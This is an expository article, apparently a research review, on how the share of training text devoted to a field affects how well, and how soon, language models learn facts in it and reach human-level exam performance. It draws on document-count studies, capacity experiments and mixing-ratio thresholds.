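# How a domain's share of training text affects when language models reach human level in it

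## What data share and human level mean

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train them on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web. The fraction of this text that belongs to one subject or language is its data share. Sport has a much larger share than mining, and English than Welsh, and models tend to do better on the subjects and languages that the collection covers well. Researchers and forecasters would like to know whether models also reach human level sooner in fields with more text. Both "more text" and "human level" have several meanings, and the answer can change with the meaning.

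### Pretraining and where its text comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used 90 to 95% of the training computation for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. A shorter "mid-training" stage on selected text used the rest. In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers fine-tune the model on example answers and reward it for producing good ones.

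Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of this archive. Filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

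Filtering can remove most of the text in a web crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the C4 corpus, which Google made in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot. The English part of the snapshot had 1.4 trillion tokens. The filters dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing any word on a blocklist and pages that a classifier did not confidently identify as English. That left 156 billion tokens, about a ninth. The largest single website in the result was Google's patent search. About half the sampled pages came from servers in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

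Other corpora mix web pages with selected collections. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combines 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code and English Wikipedia, into 825 GiB of text. OLMo 2's mixture also includes code, academic papers and mathematics, but Walsh and colleagues list 3.71 trillion of its 3.90 trillion tokens, over 95%, as ordinary web pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, its sister project for textbooks, together supply 3.7 billion tokens, under 0.1%.

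### Share of the web, share of the mixture, tokens and statements

People who say that a field has "little data" may have any of four quantities in mind.

One measure of data share is the field's share of the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label web pages by topic, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. The shares were 8.1% for entertainment, 7.3% for sport and fitness, 6.5% for health, 4.1% for science and technology, and 3.1% for crime and law. Manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities shared a single "industrial" topic, which made up 1.7%.

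Developers filter and reweight web text before training, so a field's share of the training mixture can be quite different from its share of the web. When Wettig and colleagues applied a popular filter that keeps pages of educational value, science and technology rose from 4.1% to 15.8% and entertainment fell to 1.6%. Developers also set shares directly, by repeating some sources and taking only a small sample of others. A dataset's fraction of the mixture is called its mixing ratio. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, lists both the available pool and the final mixture. Code rises from 1.5% of the pool (137 billion tokens) to 6.9% of the mixture (409 billion), while web pages fall from 87% to 76%.

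A mixing ratio has little to do with how much writing exists. Wikipedia, for example, is much the same whoever trains on it, but its share differs about eightyfold between the four mixtures below, which include the one for *BloombergGPT* (2023), a finance model.

| Training mixture | Tokens of Wikipedia text | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Gao and colleagues) | about 6 billion, over three passes | 1.53% |
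| *BloombergGPT* | 24 billion | 3.35% |
| OLMo 2 (Walsh and colleagues) | 3.7 billion, with Wikibooks | under 0.1% |
| *Olmo 3* | 2.5 billion, with Wikibooks | 0.04% |

The token counts are only roughly comparable because each developer splits text into tokens differently, and leftover page markup seems to have inflated the finance model's figure. The Pile's count is an estimate based on its average of 0.29 tokens per byte.

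The third quantity is the absolute number of tokens, which can move in the opposite direction to share over time. If a field makes up 0.01% of a training run of 1 trillion tokens, the model trains on 100 million tokens about it. If the field makes up only 0.005% of a later model's 15 trillion tokens, that model trains on 750 million tokens about it, 7.5 times as many even though the share has halved. A fact that appears once in every million tokens about the field would appear 100 times in the first model's training data and 750 times in the second's.

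Within one training run, ranking fields by share or by number of tokens gives the same order, because every share is a fraction of the same total. The distinction matters a great deal between runs, and comparing the dates at which models reach human level always means comparing runs. In OLMo 2, for example, the shares stayed the same while exposure rose. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the two smallest models went through the same mixture once, the 13-billion-parameter model 1.2 times and the 32-billion-parameter model 1.5 times. The models with more exposure were also larger, so we cannot tell from their better scores which of the two changes helped.

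The last measure is the number of distinct statements of a fact, which is harder to count than tokens but may be closer to what a model learns from. A press release on five hundred websites adds five hundred documents to a raw count but only one distinct statement. Such copies are common in web text. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* started with 38.7 billion filtered web documents, 67% of which were exact duplicates of others. Removing both exact and near duplicates left 9.8 billion.

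At a given data share, each fact gets fewer exposures when the domain contains more facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment that mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. Each person had five attributes, such as a birth city and an employer, for a total of 1.6 million facts. In a run of 32 billion tokens with a mixing ratio of 10%, each fact got about 100 exposures, all built from five sentence templates. With twice as many people and the same ratio, each fact would have had about 50. A small field with few facts may therefore be easier to learn than its share suggests, and a sprawling one harder.

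### Zipf's law and logarithmic scales

Frequencies in text are very uneven, in a fairly regular way. Rank the words of a long text from most to least common, and the frequency of each is roughly a constant divided by its rank, which Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, writes as

frequency = *C* / rank.

Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The law predicts about 35,000 for "of", which is close, and about 23,300 for "and", which is well below the actual count.

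Suppose a million facts followed this pattern exactly. The top thousand would then receive about 52% of all mentions, and the other 999,000 would share the rest. This great mass of rarely mentioned items is the long tail. If the top fact had a million mentions, the thousandth would have a thousand and the hundred-thousandth ten. On an ordinary chart one metre high, the bar for the thousandth fact would be a millimetre tall and the bar for the hundred-thousandth invisible. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so that the step from 10 mentions to 100 is as long as the step from 100,000 to a million. With both axes logarithmic, Zipf's law becomes a straight line, since

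log(frequency) = log *C* − log(rank).

Researchers who plot a model's accuracy against the number of times its training text mentions something use a logarithmic scale for the mentions. This scale is easy to misread. A steady climb from left to right means that each tenfold increase in mentions adds about the same amount of accuracy.

Zipf's law is an approximation even for words. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, and the best version passed a statistical test for a little over 40% of them. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* describes how the frequencies of very rare words fall faster than the simple formula predicts.

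Extending Zipf's law from words to knowledge takes a further step. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey the research and treat rare facts, niche professional expertise and languages with little digital text as parts of one long tail. They report that the field has no agreed definition of the tail, and they consider low frequency necessary but not sufficient for belonging to it. How long the tail looks depends on how finely the data is divided. The largest of Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics is only about seven times the size of the smallest, a much flatter distribution than Zipf's law predicts, partly because they deliberately merged rare topics. Divided by website, the same corpus has 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer. Similarly, the field of law is well represented, but the procedural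 rules of one county court are deep in the tail, so the data share of "law" may tell us little about either the bar examination or the county court.

### Three standards for human level

A model reaches human level on a test when it scores as well as a stated group of people. Three common standards are the pass mark, the average candidate's score and an expert's score. The crossing date is the release date of the first model to meet the chosen standard, and choosing a different standard can move that date by a year or more.

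When a model reaches human level on the American bar examination, which licenses lawyers, depends on the standard used. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that Eric Martínez later recalculated this figure against other groups, placing the same performance at the 68th percentile of people who sat the July examination and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. If human level means passing or beating the typical July candidate, GPT-4 reached it in March 2023. If it means beating the typical attorney, GPT-4 fell just short, and only a later model could meet that standard.

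Each standard can also be defined in more than one way. "Average" may refer to the people who chose to sit a test, or to people in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the machine. Most such adults have never studied law or wine, so by that standard models would have reached human level on professional examinations much earlier. "Expert" may refer to the average specialist or to the best of several. Specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports models at 85 to 88%. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, uses the best attempt by at least two researchers on each task as its expert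 baseline, which is harder to match than their average.

Comparing fields is difficult because human performance varies between them too. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, was about 17% behind human test-takers overall on the multiple-choice part, but close to them in evidence, torts and civil procedure. Human candidates do worst in civil procedure, so the small gap there may owe as much to their difficulties as to what the model had learned. A researcher who attributed it to plentiful text about civil procedure could easily be wrong.

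Romero and colleagues try to put all tests on one scale. They estimate the fraction *p* of the world's population that would answer a question correctly and define the question's level as −log*ᴮ*(*p*), where *B* is a base that they fit for each ability. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. A fair comparison of crossing dates needs a common scale like this. However, the estimate of *p* is weak because the tests cover particular groups, and the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from those groups to everyone else. Until a more reliable scale exists, the practical course is to use the same standard for every field and check whether the order of crossing changes under a different standard.

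### One event or a fast sequence

In March 2023 GPT-4 passed the bar examination and reached what OpenAI called human-level performance on most of the other professional and academic examinations it took. If fields are dated by model release, many of them reached human level on the same day.

This may have been a single event, in which a general ability to understand questions and reason about them rose past the level most examinations require, and the amount of text in each field made little difference. Alternatively, each field may have its own threshold, which depends on how much text the field has, and GPT-4 may have improved on GPT-3.5 by enough to cross many thresholds at once. In that case the crossings formed a sequence, but the gap between releases hid it. Both explanations may be partly right, with general ability raising performance in every field and the amount of text determining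 how far behind each one starts.

The two accounts lead to different expectations. If models do reach human level in some fields before others, and the amount of text determines the order, then models released close together should reach it in text-rich fields first, and the examinations that GPT-4 failed should come from fields with little text. GPT-4's results count against the second expectation. It did badly on the Advanced Placement examination in English literature and on competitive programming problems, although neither literature nor code is scarce in training corpora. Defenders of the data explanation have to argue that these tests require something that plentiful text does not teach, or that the amount of text about a subject is a poor measure of the amount that demonstrates the skill.

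Pretraining is a sensible place to look for a cause. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training with human feedback, and concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining. But OpenAI published nothing about how it assembled the training data, so nobody outside the company knows what share of it was about law, medicine or wine. Anyone who tests the idea has to estimate those shares from open corpora such as C4, the Pile and the OLMo mixtures, which differ a good deal. For example, Wikipedia's share of the Pile is more than thirty times its share of the Olmo 3 mixture.

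## How accuracy on a fact rises with the number of documents that state it

The effect of training text is easiest to measure on single facts, because nobody knows exactly which documents teach a model a broad subject such as law. For a fact such as Dante's birthplace, a researcher can search the training text for documents that mention both Dante and Florence, then ask the model where Dante was born. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using two public sets of questions, TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (drawn from real Google searches). The questions were closed-book, meaning that the models had to answer without looking anything up.

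### Finding the documents

Kandpal and colleagues first ran an entity linker over five corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia, the English part of ROOTS, and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. An entity linker is a program that finds the names of people, places and things in a text and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" get the same identifier. Processing the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers then stored a list of the documents that mention each entity.

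They then ran the linker on the questions and answers. If a question had several accepted answers, they used the most common entity among them. If the question itself named several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. The relevant document count is the number of documents that contain both the question entity and the answer entity. They dropped any question with a count of zero because a linking error was the most likely explanation. The study therefore does not cover facts missing from the training text.

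A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen "relevant" document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A count of 1,000 relevant documents may therefore include only about 330 that give the full answer. If that proportion is similar for rare and common facts, the error matters little, because on a logarithmic scale it shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. The check covered the sample as a whole, so it does not show whether the proportion is similar.

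### From ten documents to ten thousand

Kandpal and colleagues tested two model families with public training text. BLOOM has up to 176 billion parameters and was trained on ROOTS, while GPT-Neo has up to 20 billion and was trained on the Pile. Each prompt contained four solved examples before the test question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so the first ten points required about 90 extra documents and the last ten about 9,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. The GPT-Neo models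 showed the same pattern, as did both model families on Natural Questions.

Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention only the question entity, or only the answer entity. But Kandpal and colleagues found that this correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. A famous person appears in many documents, but most of them don't help with an obscure fact about that person.

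### Evidence that the documents are the cause

Confusing or badly worded questions are unlikely to explain why models do worse on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using human answers to Natural Questions, where five people had labelled some of the questions. They scored one person's answer against the other four and found that human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the trend for models. This comparison does not test human memory, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People answering from memory would probably also do worse on rare facts.

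Kandpal and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing the training text. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did about equally poorly on questions that had few.

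This is good evidence of a causal link, but some of the drop in accuracy could come from shorter training. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, and Kandpal and colleagues tested only questions whose documents they had deleted, with no untouched questions for comparison. The small drop on rare facts is also hard to interpret, because the first model got so few of them right that its accuracy could not fall much.

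In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a finer experiment that avoids both problems. They started from early saved copies of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated the next stretch of training with some documents swapped for unrelated ones, which kept the amount of training the same. They measured accuracy on facts that the original model had learned during that stretch, and used all other facts as a control group.

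When Nadkarni and colleagues swapped out the documents that mentioned both entities (0.5 to 4.7% of the stretch), accuracy on the target facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would score. Swapping out every document that mentioned either entity (17 to 44% of the stretch) stopped the learning completely. When they instead moved documents with both entities forward from a later stretch, the models learned many of the facts earlier. The control group hardly changed in any of these runs.

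Models do learn a fact from documents that mention both of its entities, but those documents are not the only source. The models may have partly learned some facts from earlier text, or inferred them from documents that each mention one entity. The relevant document count is therefore best treated as an indicator of how much useful text a model was trained on, since many more than ten documents may indirectly support a fact with a count of ten.

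The same method works on exam-style questions, which often have no pair of entities to count. For questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, Nadkarni and colleagues used a search algorithm to find training documents with similar wording and swapped them out. Accuracy on the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned fell from 85% to 47%. The smaller model's accuracy fell less, from 90% to 76%.

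Experiments on whole corpora also provide causal evidence. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ranked the documents in a large web corpus by how well they brought its word frequencies into line with those of seven tests of science and common sense. They kept the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Models trained on stricter selections did better on the seven tests, but their average score on four other tests showed no such trend. Since every model trained on the same number of tokens, the gain came from the composition of the text. But word frequencies are a crude measure, and this experiment cannot separate the effect of more statements of the tested facts from that of more text in a similar style.

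### Why different models should have the same gaps

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in their five corpora, and the counts ranked the questions in a similar order in every corpus. If each developer's training text had favoured different facts, a question that was hard for one developer's model might have been easy for another's. The rank correlation between two corpora, which is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.87 (Wikipedia with ROOTS and with the Pile) to 0.97 (ROOTS with the Pile and with C4).

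These collections agree partly because the Pile contains Wikipedia, but a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. Models from different developers should therefore be weak on the same facts, and a user who gets a wrong answer about an obscure fact has little reason to expect a better one from another model of similar size. The result also somewhat supports using open corpora as a guide to the training text of closed models, at least for judging which of two facts is more common. The result is less certain for very rare facts, because most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents.

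Tests of newer models fit this prediction. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference on whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They used the number of scholarly works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public index, as a stand-in for the amount of training text about it. Scores rose with the number of works in every model except Grok 3, where the correlation was close to zero.

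Models with the same weak spots can still differ in how much they know. In April 2026, Li observed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised researchers and computer systems that GPT-5.5 was unsure of, and that GPT-5.5 recognised more than Claude Opus 4.7. This could happen if the order of facts from easiest to hardest is much the same for all three models, but some can recall harder facts than others.

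### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Counting documents takes weeks of computing and access to the training text, which most developers keep private. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues instead used the monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often the web mentions it. They generated about 14,000 questions, called PopQA, from a database of facts with 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. They tested ten models on these questions, with between 1.3 billion and roughly 175 billion parameters.

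Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every kind of relation. The correlation was only about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, and about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. These correlations are based on individual right or wrong answers, which are much noisier than averages over groups of questions, so the correlation can be modest even when the trend is clear. "In what country is ...?" was an exception, with high accuracy regardless of popularity, probably because a place's name often suggests its country.

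Mallen and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of larger models was on questions about popular entities, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also did considerably better on rare facts. On Mallen and colleagues' 4,000 least popular questions, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. The findings probably differ because the two groups meant different things by "rare". Natural Questions mostly concerns well-known entities, even where few documents connect the question to its answer, while PopQA includes much more obscure ones. Some of the 15 to 19% may also be lucky guesses, which the country questions allow.

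Page views are a poor guide to how often training text mentions these obscure entities. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text behind the Olmo 3 models and compared them with Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among the rarest entities. The overall figure is inflated because the sample included only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, and any reasonable measure can tell those two groups apart. The weak correlation among rare entities may partly explain the flat results at the bottom of PopQA, since entities with equally few page views can differ a great deal in how often the training text mentions them.

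### Specific facts are easier to learn

Two facts with the same number of relevant documents can differ in difficulty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Scaling* that NVIDIA's headquarters is easier to remember than Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in so many unrelated contexts. Few continuations compete with the right one when a model reads "NVIDIA", and a raw document count doesn't measure this competition.

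Their predictor, size-dependent mutual information or SMI, tries to include it. Let *P*(*s*) be the fraction of training documents that mention the subject of a fact, *P*(*o*) the fraction that mention the answer, and *P*(*s*, *o*) the fraction that mention both. The first step is to compute

*I* = *P*(*s*, *o*) × log₂ [ *P*(*s*, *o*) / ( *P*(*s*) × *P*(*o*) ) ].

The fraction in square brackets is how many times more often the subject and answer appear together than they would by chance. If each appears in 10% of documents, and always with the other, they would appear together in 1% by chance, so the ratio is 10 and *I* is 0.33. If they still appear together in 10% of documents, but the subject is in 20% and the answer in 40%, they would appear together in 8% by chance. The ratio then drops to 1.25 and *I* to 0.03, even though the relevant document count is the same.

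Jiang and colleagues then take the logarithm of *I*, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the result MI. The last step brings in the number of parameters, Φ:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ).

A larger model has a smaller exponent. Because MI is at most 1, the smaller exponent gives a larger SMI, and so a slightly higher predicted accuracy for the same fact.

They tested the predictor on 12,671 facts of 15 types, using 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, including three they trained themselves. They asked about each fact in 20 phrasings, 20 times each. They grouped facts with similar scores, fitted a straight line to the groups' accuracy, and computed R², the fraction of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. For models with more than a billion parameters, R² was between 0.72 and 0.87 with SMI, and between 0.57 and 0.78 with the logarithm of the relevant document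 count. The table shows results for four of these models, including one from Pythia, another family trained on the Pile. Its last two columns cover only the fifth of facts whose subject and answer appear together least often.

| Model | R², document count | R², SMI | R², document count, rarest fifth | R², SMI, rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 1.1 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
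| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The improvement is consistent across all 24 models, and specificity is a plausible reason for it. But the figures are group averages, so they overstate how well SMI predicts whether a model knows a particular fact. The comparison for the rarest fifth also favours SMI, because facts chosen for their low document counts vary little in those counts, so the counts cannot predict much.

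Very little of the improvement comes from the term for model size. Between 1.1 billion and 176 billion parameters, the exponent falls only from 1.033 to 1.027, which raises the SMI of a fact with an MI of 0.5 from 0.489 to 0.491. Removing the size term lowers R² by less than 0.01. SMI measures which facts a given model will know, but gives little indication of how much more a larger model would know.

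Two cases that Jiang and colleagues examined show the appeal of specificity and a limit of their formula, SMI. In one training corpus, the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC appeared in 398 paragraphs, 172 of which also mentioned Budapest, and the model named Budapest as the club's headquarters 66% of the time. Paris and Europe appeared together in 3.8 million paragraphs, but the model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time, presumably because it preferred "France", which is also true. Raw counts and SMI both wrongly rank Paris and Europe far above Csepel and Budapest. In a corpus of a billion paragraphs, *I* would be about 0.006 for Paris and Europe and about 0.0000016 for Csepel and Budapest, because the formula still multiplies by how often the pair appears. The share of the subject's paragraphs that mention the answer predicts these two cases better, at 43% for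 Csepel and 18% for Paris.

A small technical profession with distinctive names for its tools and procedures may be easier for a model to learn than its share of the training text suggests, while one that gives everyday words special meanings may be harder. This is still a guess for professional knowledge, because the test used simple facts such as birthplaces and capitals.

### How large a model would rare facts need?

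Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to make up for scarce text. They took the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size. A straight line fit the results with an R² of 0.98. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match human annotators or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) for "competitive" accuracy, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

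This 2022 forecast was based on one family of models that answered directly from memory, and it does not account for models that look facts up or reason before they answer. The line rises so slowly that a small change in its slope or in the target changes the forecast by a factor of a thousand. The human target was also high because the annotators could read the relevant text.

Smith and colleagues made a newer estimate from 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

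score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19).

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. At the bottom of the curve, models invent nearly all their references, and a little more text barely changes the score. Scores climb steadily in the middle and level off near the top. A curve of this shape could also reconcile the two earlier studies, if PopQA's most obscure questions lie on the flat bottom and the rare facts in Natural Questions on the slope.

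Based on the two coefficients, having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score by as much as doubling the number of parameters. If fields followed the same rule, a field with a tenth as much text as another would need a model only about twice as large to reach the same score, so fields that reached human level at different times could easily seem to reach it together. This estimate is rough because the curve accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, nobody varied the amount of text experimentally, and a count of scholarly works is an indirect measure of training text.

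For very rare topics the gap remains large. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. That is far below a quadrillion, but the tasks differ. When a model can list any ten references, it can give the ones it recalls best, whereas a trivia question requires one particular fact.

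Li's results suggest that, even with newer training methods, models that answer from memory need more parameters to know more rare facts. Li tested models on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 models with public parameters, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.91. Among 100 such models with known release dates, newer ones did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty range included zero. Small models improved a great deal at reasoning over the same period.

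## Why models of limited size leave rare material unlearned

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and each can store a limited amount of information. If the training text contains more than the parameters can store, some of it must go unlearned. The rarest material is the most likely to be left out, because learning it improves the model's average prediction the least. Researchers have tested this explanation by training small models on facts about invented people and by asking current models very obscure questions.

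### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training small models only on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Naming one of the 263 possible employers, for example, takes log₂ 263, or about 8 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A whole biography, leaving out the name, comes to 47.6 bits.

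The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered between 10,000 and 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. After 1,000 exposures, the depth, width and design of the network made little difference to this capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or about 290 million such biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

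The exact figure depends on the method. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated what a model memorises about particular training examples from the general patterns it learns, and arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Seven billion parameters may have room for Wikipedia, but much larger models still fail on obscure trivia, partly because the rest of the training text competes with the useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of one part biographies to seven parts junk text. With 100 exposures per fact, the models stored one-twentieth as much about the biographies as they did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than models given 100 exposures without junk.

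### A threshold in the mixing ratio

Gu and colleagues found the same competition when they trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web pages instead of junk. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. After training, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with the right city.

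Models with 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 1.28 million people. Their accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 10, 20 or 30% of the training text, but reached 80% when the share was 40%. For models with 70 million parameters and biographies of 320,000 people, accuracy was near zero up to a share of 25% and climbed steadily once the share passed 30%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed thresholds. When the share was fixed and model size varied, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size, then rose quickly above 60%. A higher share lowered the critical size.

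The models that failed to learn the biographies had more than enough capacity to store them. At about 47.6 bits each, 1.28 million biographies contain roughly 60 million bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 410 million parameters could store several times that much.

Too few exposures don't explain the failure either. At a ratio of 40%, each biography appeared about 100 times in the larger model's training. Gu and colleagues trained another model of that size at 20% for four times as long, showing it each biography about 200 times, and accuracy stayed near zero. They also trained the 70-million-parameter model at 20% for 16 times as long. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, again with almost no effect.

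For these small models, a field's share of the training data matters beyond the number of exposures it provides. If that share shrinks and the model stays the same size, the model could fail to learn the field even as the number of tokens from the field grows.

Longer training helps above the threshold. As the ratio fell from 80% to 40%, the training that the 70-million-parameter model needed rose in proportion to 1/ratio. Below 40%, it rose much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as long to reach 40% accuracy as an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted. A long enough run might succeed at any ratio, but the required length soon becomes impractical as the ratio falls.

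### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu and colleagues compare a model to a knapsack. Someone packing a bag too small for everything should take the items with the most value for the space they occupy. For a language model, an item's value is how much it lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss on one token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Training pushes down the average loss over the whole mixture, so a well-trained model should end up close to the best packing for its size, even though no separate step allocates capacity.

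Suppose that one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on web text by 4 points or the loss on biographies by 12. If biographies make up 10% of the mixture, spending the unit on web text lowers the average loss by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 for biographies. The unit is better spent on web text, even though it would lower the loss on biographies by more. If biographies make up 30%, the figures are 2.8 for web text and 3.6 for biographies, so the unit is better spent on biographies. The critical mixing ratio is 25%, where both choices lower the average loss by 3 points.

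The jump is sharp because all the biographies are equally common. If storing one of them is worthwhile, storing the others is too. Web text has both very common and very rare patterns, and a model that captures the common ones first gets less and less from each further unit of capacity. Gu and colleagues describe this with a power law, in which *M* is the model's capacity and *C*, *A* and α are constants:

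web loss = *C* + *A* × *M*^(−α).

Differentiating this gives the value of one more unit of capacity spent on web text, which is α*A* × *M*^(−(α + 1)). A unit spent on biographies lowers the biography loss by *p*, the frequency of each fact within the biographies. If the mixing ratio is *r*, storing the biographies becomes worthwhile when

*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × α*A* × *M*^(−(α + 1)).

When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and the critical mixing ratio is approximately

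*r* = α*A* / (*p* × *M*^(α + 1)).

The critical ratio therefore falls as a power of model size. It also depends on how many facts the collection contains. Doubling the number of facts halves *p* and so doubles the ratio that the collection needs. (Gu and colleagues accordingly got better results by leaving out some of the biographies or by stating facts more briefly.)

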